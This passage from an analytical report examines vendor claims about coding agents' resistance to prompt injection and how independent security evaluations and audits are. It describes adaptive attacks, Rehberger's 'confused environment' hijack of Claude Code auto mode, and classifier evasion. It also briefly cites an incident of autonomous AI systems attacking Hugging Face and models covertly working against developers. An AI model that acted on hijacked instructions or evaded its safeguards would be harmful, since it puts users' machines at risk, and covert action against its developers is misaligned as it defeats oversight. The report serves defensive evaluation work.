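| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Auto mode clearly worked against these attacks on Opus 4.8, cutting successful attempts from about 400 to one. Chance can't explain a difference that large, even if the results were heavily clustered by scenario, because the attacks had succeeded in 81 scenarios without safeguards.

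Anthropic ran the test internally on Claude Cowork, another of its agent products, so the result doesn't directly measure Claude Code. The unprotected baseline is also artificial. Cowork always uses probes, which automatically check what the agent reads for hostile instructions, but Anthropic switched them off to measure the bare model. A customer who turns on auto mode in Cowork would therefore see a smaller improvement than the table suggests. And with no successes in 129 scenarios, the upper bound on the attack success rate in similar scenarios is still about 2.3%.

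The Decoder, a technology news site, reported this earlier zero result under a headline saying that Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in browsers, but noted that the result held only with auto mode on. Opus 5 failed in 11 scenarios without safeguards, so the result depended on the safeguards as well as the model, although the headline attributes it to the model.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

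A larger sample would lower the upper bound, but only for attacks like those in the sample. The Trajectory Labs scenarios were a fixed attack set, meaning that the testers chose the attacks in advance and didn't change them in response to the product's defences. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack for the specific defence being tested and revises it until it works or the attacker gives up.

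Keeping the attacks secret from Anthropic addressed the concern that the company might have prepared for them, but the test didn't show how auto mode would hold up against an attacker who had prepared for it. The attacks had been optimised against Opus 4.7, and when they failed against Opus 5, nobody found out why and tried again, as a real attacker would.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. When the team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

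To automate their attacks, the researchers used a program that proposed several at a time, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the most promising to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model suggested changes to the wording. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model further on what had worked. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand.

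Two of the defences added text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model does not lose track of it. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences, and people in the competition produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

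Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these two defences in place and the kinds that worked without them. The defences stopped a particular list of attacks, either through training or by chance, and an attacker could get past them by rewording a familiar trick.

None of the 12 defences was auto mode, so the paper doesn't show that auto mode would fail too. The researchers also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how much effort it would take. A defence that took weeks instead of minutes to beat would fail by their standard but still protect many companies. But the paper does show that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker, since most of the defences the researchers broke had such a result.

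Anthropic accepts this argument. It cites the paper in the Opus 5 system card and warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's main authors, contributed to the auto mode announcement.

Anthropic argues that adaptive tests are harsher than real life, because an attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks discovery with each attempt. This is a fair point about a company's private configuration, but it is less persuasive for a product's default settings, because anyone can install Claude Code and practise on their own computer, where nobody will notice failed attempts.

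### What more attempts and better attackers find

The system card also reports a coding test with a stronger attacker called Shade. This tool, from the security company Gray Swan, improves its attacks through automated search and training, with help from people. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. With Anthropic's probes switched on, the figures fell to 0.18% of attempts and 4 of 40 scenarios.

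If Shade had made only 10 attempts per scenario, as in the Trajectory Labs test, the average number of successes with probes on would have been 0.7, and Anthropic could easily have reported another zero. The 200 attempts showed that a persistent attacker could get through in a tenth of the scenarios. Auto mode adds a second check to the probes, so it would probably have done better, but the card gives no figure for it in this test.

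Even Shade was not fully adaptive here. It had trained on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, and Anthropic then used it on Opus 5 without further training. Practising against the model under test seems to help the attacker. The system card says that results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 15-attempt benchmark are not directly comparable with the others, because the benchmark's attacks came from a competition in which Gemini was one of the targets. By the same reasoning, the models in the Trajectory Labs test had an advantage over Opus 4.7, because the attackers had practised on Opus 4.7.

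NIST, the US standards institute, considers competitions of this sort a distinctive way to test AI systems under pressure, because participants develop new attacks instead of replaying old ones. Anthropic's earlier system cards included results from a bounty programme in which outsiders attacked its latest model directly, but the company was still setting up the programme for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

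Anthropic's announcement of auto mode includes one result from testers looking for its weak points, and it was not zero. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode's classifier would miss. Anthropic used a set of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. On these new attacks, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

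The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic had fixed something more general than the examples it was given. Anthropic warns readers not to take 7% as the miss rate in normal use, because Apollo built the attacks to find failures and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. That warning is right, and it also applies to the zero, because both figures measure how auto mode did against one collection of attacks.

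An attack success rate of zero on one kind of task also may not hold on another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test in February 2026, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, the second figure was still 57.1%.

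The coding result also didn't last. Only months later, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in the coding test with Shade. Opus 4.8 may have been easier to manipulate than its predecessor, but a better attacker would also raise the success rate, so a vendor's zero can go out of date even if the product stays the same.

### Johann Rehberger's attack

On August 26, less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. Two variants of the attack ran the attacker's code in 3 of 5 runs each, and a third did so in 4 of 5. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the user only asked for a summary of a web page, and that the code was a harmless demonstration.

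Five runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% interval for 3 successes in 5 runs is about 15% to 95%, and for 4 in 5 it is about 28% to 99%. The runs also repeat essentially one scenario, so they don't measure how often attacks in general would succeed. Rehberger acknowledged this, calling the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

The number of runs matters much less for showing that an attack exists, because one success is enough. No number of failed attempts can prove that every attack will fail. Even the lower bound of the first interval, 15%, is far above the 4.1% upper bound from the Trajectory Labs test.

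The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different attacks. Suppose that one scenario in every 100 is as effective as Rehberger's, succeeding 70% of the time, and that the other 99 never work. The average success rate is then 0.7%, and a random sample of 72 scenarios has about a 48% chance of missing the effective one. If it does, testers could run every scenario in the sample ten times and accurately report zero. But an attacker who has found the effective scenario has no reason to use the others, and will succeed 70% of the time. An average over many attacks is therefore useful for predicting how an agent will handle careless or generic attacks, but is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do.

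In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison (2026) points out in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the safety mechanism had allowed the program to start and then prevented Claude from shutting it down. A classifier can label a command that kills a running program as destructive, whatever the reason for the command. A test that counts only successful attacks would miss this problem, because the problem affects how much damage an attack does after it succeeds.

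### Was it prompt injection?

A reader of the discussion site Lobsters objected that Rehberger's attack wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because Claude never followed malicious instructions from the website. Willison agreed and called it "more of a confused environment attack". The attacker had arranged the files in Claude's environment so that a sensible action had a harmful result.

The objection is correct. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, and an attack of another kind can't refute that result, so it doesn't contradict the literal wording of Anthropic's claim. But this gives a customer much less reassurance. Someone who lets an agent read web pages wants to know whether a hostile page can take over their computer, and has no reason to care whether the agent obeyed an instruction or was tricked in another way.

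The attack also exposes a weakness in the idea that auto mode has two separate defences: probes that check what Claude reads and a classifier that checks what it proposes to do. In the system card, Anthropic says that the two layers "fail independently", so an attack has to defeat both. If each layer missed 10% of attacks, independent failures would let through only 1%, but as many as 10% would get through if the same attacks got past both. Rehberger's attack contained no instructions for the probes to find, and each step looked reasonable when the classifier checked it. An attacker who avoids anything suspicious can therefore defeat both layers with one design.

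Crosley's 2026 blog post, *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, points out that the classifier judges one action at a time, but the danger in this case came from the combination of several. To catch the attack, the classifier would have had to work out how an earlier step had changed the effect of a later one.

The objection also doesn't apply to every successful attack on auto mode. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that used prompt injections spread through the source code of a software library. When a user asked Claude Code in auto mode or Codex in Auto-review to check the library for security problems, the injections led the tool to run the attacker's code. The affected Claude models included Sonnet 5, which had scored zero in the Trajectory Labs test.

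### Anthropic's position

Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic before publishing it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic added that auto mode exists for convenience and that its "best-effort classifier" does not guarantee security. Anthropic did not answer a request for comment from The Register, which also covered the attack. The reply is consistent with Anthropic's announcement, which warned of remaining risk.

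Crosley reports that Anthropic closed the case as "Informative", its label for reports it doesn't treat as flaws to fix. Anthropic considers the real protection against a chain of harmless-looking steps to be isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and limiting its network connections. Rehberger complained that this was inconsistent with advertising an attack success rate of 0.00%. Crosley thinks Anthropic's reply was honest and the mistake was marketing the number as if it were a property of the product.

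Crosley's reading is more convincing. No classifier can catch everything, and a vendor that admits this gives its customers a reason to add other protections. But customers who saw only the zero, or heard the stronger claims of Anthropic's employees, would have had little reason to think they needed any. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by stating, next to the zero, the upper bound and the fact that no one had tried to adapt the attacks to auto mode.

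In early September, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code in which auto mode approves fewer actions without asking. For example, it no longer automatically approves attempts to evade limits on network traffic unless the customer has marked them as expected. It also asks before it first reads a file outside the project's folders. Crosley notes that Anthropic did not say whether these changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

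Rehberger and Willison both recommend running unattended agents in a sandbox, with limited network access and without passwords or keys that an attacker could use. A sandbox limits what an attacker gains from a successful attack, so it is useful whether the true success rate is 4% or 0.01%. Auto mode is worth having inside the sandbox because it makes successful attacks rarer and also catches accidents.

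### The claim that survives

The evidence supports a narrow version of Anthropic's claim. In July 2026, three Claude models running in auto mode in Claude Code 2.1.205 resisted all 72 unfamiliar prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. If those scenarios are typical of a wider group of attacks, fewer than about 4% of that group would probably have worked. This is a good result, and the same attacks often succeeded against a leading competitor's model.

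The result is mostly due to the models, which resisted nearly every attack without auto mode. Anthropic can fairly claim that auto mode greatly reduces successful injections, but only on the basis of its internal browser test. Neither test supports the claim that auto mode stops attackers who study it first, and Rehberger's attack is direct evidence that it doesn't always do so.

Even the narrow claim applies only to the versions tested. Anthropic has changed auto mode since July, and in November its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to one of the three models. The newer versions may well be harder to attack, but a company that installs Claude Code today would be relying on a test of earlier versions.

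## How independent are red-team exercises and published evaluations?

Anthropic described the Trajectory Labs test, in which no attack succeeded against auto mode, as an "independent evaluation". Trajectory Labs is a separate company, but Anthropic commissioned the test and announced the results itself. A test can be independent in some respects and not in others, so it helps to ask five questions about it:

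- **Who pays?** A tester who hopes for another contract has a reason not to embarrass the client.
- **Who chooses the attacks?** A vendor that chooses them can pick ones its product already resists.
- **What access does the tester have?** Someone who sees only the finished product may miss failures that the vendor's records would reveal.
- **Who controls publication?** A vendor with control can leave out bad results.
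- **Can others repeat the test?** If nobody can, readers have to trust whoever ran it.

Control over publication matters even if every published number is accurate. The previous section described a product that fails one scenario in every 100. A random sample of 72 scenarios has about a 48% chance of containing no failures. If a vendor commissions five such tests, each with its own sample, it has about a 96% chance of getting at least one result with no failures, which it can then publish. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but a reader who sees one published result with no failures can't tell how many tests the vendor ran.

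The answers differ between kinds of test:

| Kind of test | Who pays | Who chooses the attacks | Tester's access | Who controls publication | Can others repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Vendor | Mostly the vendor | Often includes unreleased models | Vendor | Rarely |
| Commissioned red-teaming | Usually the vendor | Usually the tester, within an agreed scope | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the contract | Rarely |
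| Public competition | Sponsors, often vendors | Participants, within the rules | Whatever the organiser provides | Organiser | If the organiser releases the attacks |
| Bug bounty | Vendor, for reports it accepts | Researcher | Usually the same as a customer's | Depends on the programme's rules | Once the details are public |
| Academic benchmark | Universities, grants or employers | Researchers | Usually the same as a customer's | Researchers | Usually |
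| Government test | Taxpayers | Government institute | Ranges from public to privileged | Institute, sometimes with the vendor | Sometimes |

No kind of test is best for every question, partly because the goals conflict. For example, keeping attacks secret prevents vendors from preparing for them but makes the test harder to repeat.

### System cards

Vendors write their own system cards, but the cards can still include unfavorable results. The Claude Opus 5 system card reports that attacks by the tool Shade sometimes succeeded even with Anthropic's probes switched on. However, Anthropic chose the tests and settings, and readers can't tell whether it omitted any results.

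Some system cards include work by outsiders. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed, without payment, how well the model could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

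METR discloses at the top of its summary that it was unpaid but depended on the vendor for most of its evidence. The assessment did not cover prompt injection. A security test on the same terms would be useful, but it would mostly check the vendor's reasoning and add only a little new evidence.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes terms that give the vendor more control. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the results. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. The accuracy review matters because a vendor and a tester who disagree about a finding will often disagree about whether it is accurate. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, the terms of the agreement are also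 confidential, so an assessor bound by them couldn't tell readers what limits it had worked under without OpenAI's permission.

OpenAI gives a better example in the same document. When it released gpt-oss, its freely downloadable models, it asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst harm someone could do by retraining them. It then published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. This shows readers where the reviewers and the company disagreed, though it doesn't make the estimate independent.

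### Apollo Research's tests of auto mode

Apollo Research's exercise on Claude Code, described in the previous section, is a good example of commissioned red-teaming because it included a fix and a second test on withheld attacks. Anthropic reports that the attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats, and that Apollo recommended improvements. Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a project is public or private.

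The overall miss rate, which fell from 12% to 7%, covers both the withheld attacks and the ones Anthropic had seen. For the withheld attacks alone, Anthropic says only that the new classifier caught about half of those the old one missed and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. If the old classifier missed 120 of 1,000 withheld attacks (12%), the new one would miss about 60 of those and about 18 of the other 880, a miss rate of about 7.8%. On that assumption, most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

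The result would be less impressive if the old classifier had a lower miss rate. If it had missed 40 of the 1,000, the update would have fixed 20 of those misses but added about 19 new ones, for a total of 39. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the number of withheld attacks and the miss rates before and after the update.

Apollo designed the attacks, and keeping some of them secret prevented Anthropic from tuning the classifier to pass the second test. In these respects the exercise was fairly independent. But Anthropic published the results and did not say whether it paid Apollo. It also did not release the attacks or say how many there were, so nobody else can repeat the test. The exercise tested the classifier on recorded sessions, so it did not show how often a live agent would propose the harmful action.

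Even so, a buyer learns more from this exercise than from a single score, because it led to a fix and then tested that fix.

### Competitions and bug bounties

A competition recruits many attackers, who can change their approach when something fails. In the 2025 competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people found 265 successful attacks on the Spotlighting defence. That count isn't an attack success rate, because it leaves out the failed attempts.

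The sponsor influences the result by setting the rules, since participants look for whatever earns a prize. Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and democracy, reports that OpenAI asked participants in one public red-teaming challenge to look for flaws including strategic deception, deliberate underperformance in tests, and inappropriate use of tools or theft of data. Only the last is close to what a company worries about when it lets a coding agent read strangers' bug reports, so a model could do well in most of that challenge and still obey an instruction hidden in a bug report.

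Bug bounties give researchers more freedom, but the vendor decides which reports to reward. OpenAI describes its programme as a way to "recognize and reward" researchers who help keep its technology secure. Bounties help find individual flaws, but they don't help estimate how common those flaws are, because nobody counts the failed attempts. If a vendor receives no reports for a year, the product may be very secure, or the rewards may be too small to attract skilled people.

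A vendor can also decide that a working attack is not a flaw it needs to fix, as Anthropic did with Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode. A vendor's count of accepted flaws can therefore leave out attacks a customer would care about.

### Academic and government tests

Academic researchers usually need no permission from the vendor, because they test the product that customers use. This lets them publish unfavourable results, such as the 66.5% attack success rate in IssueTrojanBench. Publishing the details also makes mistakes easier to find. Readers of the CIPR paper, for example, can spot and discount its implausible completion figure for Claude Code, which they couldn't do if a vendor published only an average.

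Researchers who are independent of the vendor can still have an interest in the results. Many researchers who test coding agents work for security companies, which benefit when people worry about attacks. Academic results can also be out of date by the time they are published, because researchers rarely see a new version before its release.

Governments can pay for their own tests and sometimes get early access. The main institutes are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute. In 2025, with OpenAI's cooperation, CAISI found two previously unknown software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI's testers could take over the agent about half the time by combining the flaws with an attack on the model. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

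CAISI can test a publicly downloadable model without the vendor's cooperation. Later in 2025 it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that agents built on the most secure of them were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. DeepSeek had no control over the attacks or the report. But CAISI is part of the US government, which was openly promoting American AI at the time, so it wasn't disinterested either. Other people can download the models and check the finding, which is a better safeguard than trusting CAISI's motives.

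When vendors do cooperate, they may also influence which government findings the public sees. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it had worked with both governments' institutes and that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". A buyer should therefore look for the institute's own report, because knowing that a government tested a model is not enough to judge how the model did.

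### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR now has "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

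METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require narrow redactions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the announcement, gives examples of what Anthropic can remove, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This makes it risky for Anthropic to hide an embarrassing finding by calling it confidential.

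In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets them publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The assessors have different tasks:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Terms specific to this assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two public reports; OpenAI cannot redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
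| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models | One public report, with no results from models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Versions of the model and records from training and monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
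| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working at OpenAI with Goodfire's software | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's conditions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

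Apollo's terms are stricter about conversations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. This right is a clear improvement on the 2025 contract excerpts, which made the terms themselves confidential.

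The access is still narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Von Arx has the better argument about the original promise, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level".

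Goodfire's role is the least independent of the four. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI, the company it is assessing, though its work may well help make OpenAI's models safer.

None of this yet helps someone choosing a coding agent. Transluce was due to start only in early December, and Apollo's pilot runs for four months. The assessments at OpenAI also concern models that misbehave on their own, whereas a buyer needs to know whether an outsider can manipulate a product that otherwise works normally, so a favourable report from Apollo or Transluce would be weak evidence of resistance to prompt injection.

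### How METR disclosed what it could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how an evaluator can be honest about missing evidence. It covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not the security of Claude Code or any other tool. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analysed.

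Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the narrow categories in its October agreement. METR opens its report by disclosing that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and gives Anthropic's reason, that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

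Readers can see from these disclosures how much they are taking on trust, though they still can't check the estimate. Without the disclosures, a reader might assume that the published evidence was the main basis for the conclusions. The same practice would work for a security test. Suppose an evaluator reports that a coding agent resisted 95% of attacks, but the vendor removes the results for each type of attack. The successful attacks might be spread evenly across types, or they might include every attempt to make the agent install a malicious package. If the report disclosed that the vendor withheld the breakdown, the buyer would know not to assume that the failures were evenly spread.

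METR has also published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research had not adequately supported its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's next report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but added that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

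### Objections to independent tests

Vendors can train their products to pass any public test. If a vendor trains a model on the attacks in a benchmark, the model's score will rise even if it is no better at resisting new ones. The usual solution is to keep the attacks secret, as Apollo did for its retest, but then nobody can check whether the attacks were varied or made sense. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

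A tester can get most of the benefits of both secret and public attacks by keeping a set secret while it is in use, then releasing it and writing a new one. Before the test, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the attack files. Once the files are released, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches, which confirms that the files weren't altered. This takes more work than reusing one benchmark for years, because someone has to keep inventing attacks.

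Publishing attacks can also help criminals, especially before the vendor has fixed the flaw. That justifies a delay, and may justify never releasing the exact text of an attack that still works. It doesn't justify withholding the number of attempts and successes or the product version, because an attacker can't do much with those. A delay also needs a deadline. GitLab, for example, took nearly thirteen months to release the kind of link filter that joaxcar had recommended.

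The concern that commissioned testers depend on their clients is harder to answer, because testers can depend on companies for more than money. METR does much of its work unpaid, but acknowledges that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that METR's need for good relations with the companies affected its process and how hard it contested their redactions. A company that dislikes a report can decline to take part next time.

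METR's critical reviews show that this pressure doesn't prevent unfavourable findings. It probably has more effect on decisions readers never see, such as which redactions an evaluator accepts or which questions it leaves out. Settling publication rights before the work begins would help, because the evaluator then wouldn't have to bargain over individual findings. Funding from governments or groups of customers would help more, though the vendor would still control access to anything it hasn't released.

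AI companies and evaluators sometimes say that outsiders need special access to assess these systems properly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses failures in the company's procedures and dangers that arise earlier, during training or internal use. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, and argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that problem.

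The argument is strong for the risks Apollo studies, but weaker for a coding agent's resistance to attack. Customers and attackers both deal with the released product, so a tester with an ordinary subscription can examine what matters most. Rehberger needed no special access to show that auto mode could fail. Deeper access would still help a tester find out why a defence failed, or how often its classifier blocks legitimate work. A vendor can't reasonably dismiss a working attack because an outsider found it, but an outsider who finds nothing has less reason for confidence than someone who has seen the vendor's records.

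### What a published security evaluation should disclose

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer and report their findings publicly. This is also a good starting point for coding agents, because it makes the vendor commit to a claim before anyone knows the result. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers don't have to work out the terms themselves.

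A published security evaluation should disclose at least the following, none of which requires releasing a working attack:

- the claim under test, the threat model, the date, and the exact versions and settings of the product, the harness and the model;
- who paid, whether in money, computing or access, and whether the tester has other business with the vendor;
- who chose the attacks, whether the vendor had seen them, and whether the testers adapted them to this product's defences;
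- how many different scenarios the test included, how many attempts the testers made at each, and how many of each succeeded;
- what counted as a success, and how the testers checked the scoring;
- results for the same model without the safeguard, along with how much useful work the agent completed and how often it raised false alarms;
- what access the testers asked for and what the vendor refused;
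- who could edit, delay or block the report, what the vendor removed, and whether the removals affected the conclusions;
- which failures the vendor repaired, with results on withheld attacks reported separately from results on attacks it had seen;
- whether the vendor commissioned other tests of the same claim and did not publish them;
- what another tester would need to repeat the work, and when the attacks will become available if they are secret for now.

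## What do certificates, contracts and law require a vendor to show?

Vendors choose which of their own test results to publish, so a cautious buyer may prefer evidence the vendor has to provide, such as an auditor's report, a promise in a contract or a disclosure required by law. Most of these obligations concern how a company runs its systems or what it may claim in advertisements. Few require it to measure how often outsiders can manipulate its coding agent, and fewer still require it to show customers the result.

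### What an auditor signs for SOC 2

Many US software companies offer customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the company's controls, the rules and safeguards that protect customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Its *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus)* (2023) cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

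Companies usually share these reports only with customers and business partners, but one for the evaluator METR is online. In the *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), METR's managers describe the platform METR uses to test AI models and list the controls that protect it. These include background checks on new staff, security training within thirty days of hiring, encryption of stored data and continuous scans for vulnerabilities. The auditor, Insight Assurance, gives its opinion that the description is fair and that the controls are suitably designed to provide "reasonable assurance" that METR would meet its security commitments.

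METR wrote both the commitments and the controls. The auditor judges whether the controls satisfy the criteria but does not estimate how often an attack would succeed. A vendor of coding agents could list a control against prompt injection and have the auditor examine it, but SOC 2 does not require an attack success rate.

METR's report is Type 1, which covers the design of the controls on a single day. The opinion holds only "if its controls operated effectively", which the auditor did not test. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period. The *CDCK 2026 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2026) from Discourse, which makes forum software, covers a full year. If a company promises to review staff access every quarter, a Type 1 auditor checks whether that rule is sensible, and a Type 2 auditor also looks for evidence that the reviews took place.

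A buyer should check what the auditor left out. METR runs its platform on Amazon's cloud, but its auditor, Insight Assurance, did not examine Amazon's services. Many coding tools similarly depend on another company's model, so an auditor could examine the tool's vendor thoroughly without looking at the model that reads bug reports from strangers.

The date an opinion covers also matters. Insight Assurance signed its opinion on December 16, 2025, but the opinion describes the platform as of August 1. METR discloses in the report that it changed its main internal service between those dates. Such a change is normal, but a coding agent may go through several models in four and a half months.

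The quality of the examination also varies. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes software companies that promise SOC 2 reports within weeks or even hours and pass the work to networks of small accounting firms. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, says some firms' reports are identical except for the client's logo. O'Brien and the article's other critics work for competitors of the cheap providers. The providers reply that they make SOC 2 more efficient and accessible. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) shares the critics' concern. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the institute planned, starting in June 2026, to contact the people who review such firms' work.

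### What ISO certificates add

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is one for managing AI. Both apply to a company's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and routines for that subject. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015), a certificate demonstrates that the system conforms to the standard, is effectively implemented, and can consistently achieve the company's own policy and objectives.

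For ISO/IEC 27001 certification, a company assesses its security risks, decides how to treat them, and records which of the standard's 93 reference controls it applies and why. A buyer can learn more from that record, called the statement of applicability, than from the certificate. If the company has identified prompt injection as a risk, an auditor may ask how the company deals with it, but the standard doesn't include a test for prompt injection.

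The AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, published as *Information technology* (2023), requires a company to assess and treat the risks of its AI systems, monitor the results and keep improving, but it lets the company set its own AI objectives. One of its controls, as paraphrased in Cyberday's *AI system verification and validation*, requires the company to document how it tests its AI systems and specify the criteria for testing.

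Two products with the same certificate can differ greatly in how easily outsiders can manipulate them. Suppose one vendor releases an agent only if fewer than 1% of injection attempts succeed, while another accepts 15% because its agent runs in a sandbox. Both could earn the certificate if they justified their limits and followed their procedures, and a buyer couldn't tell from the certificate which limit each vendor had set. Letting vendors set their own limits is reasonable in a standard that has to suit hospitals and banks as well as software companies.

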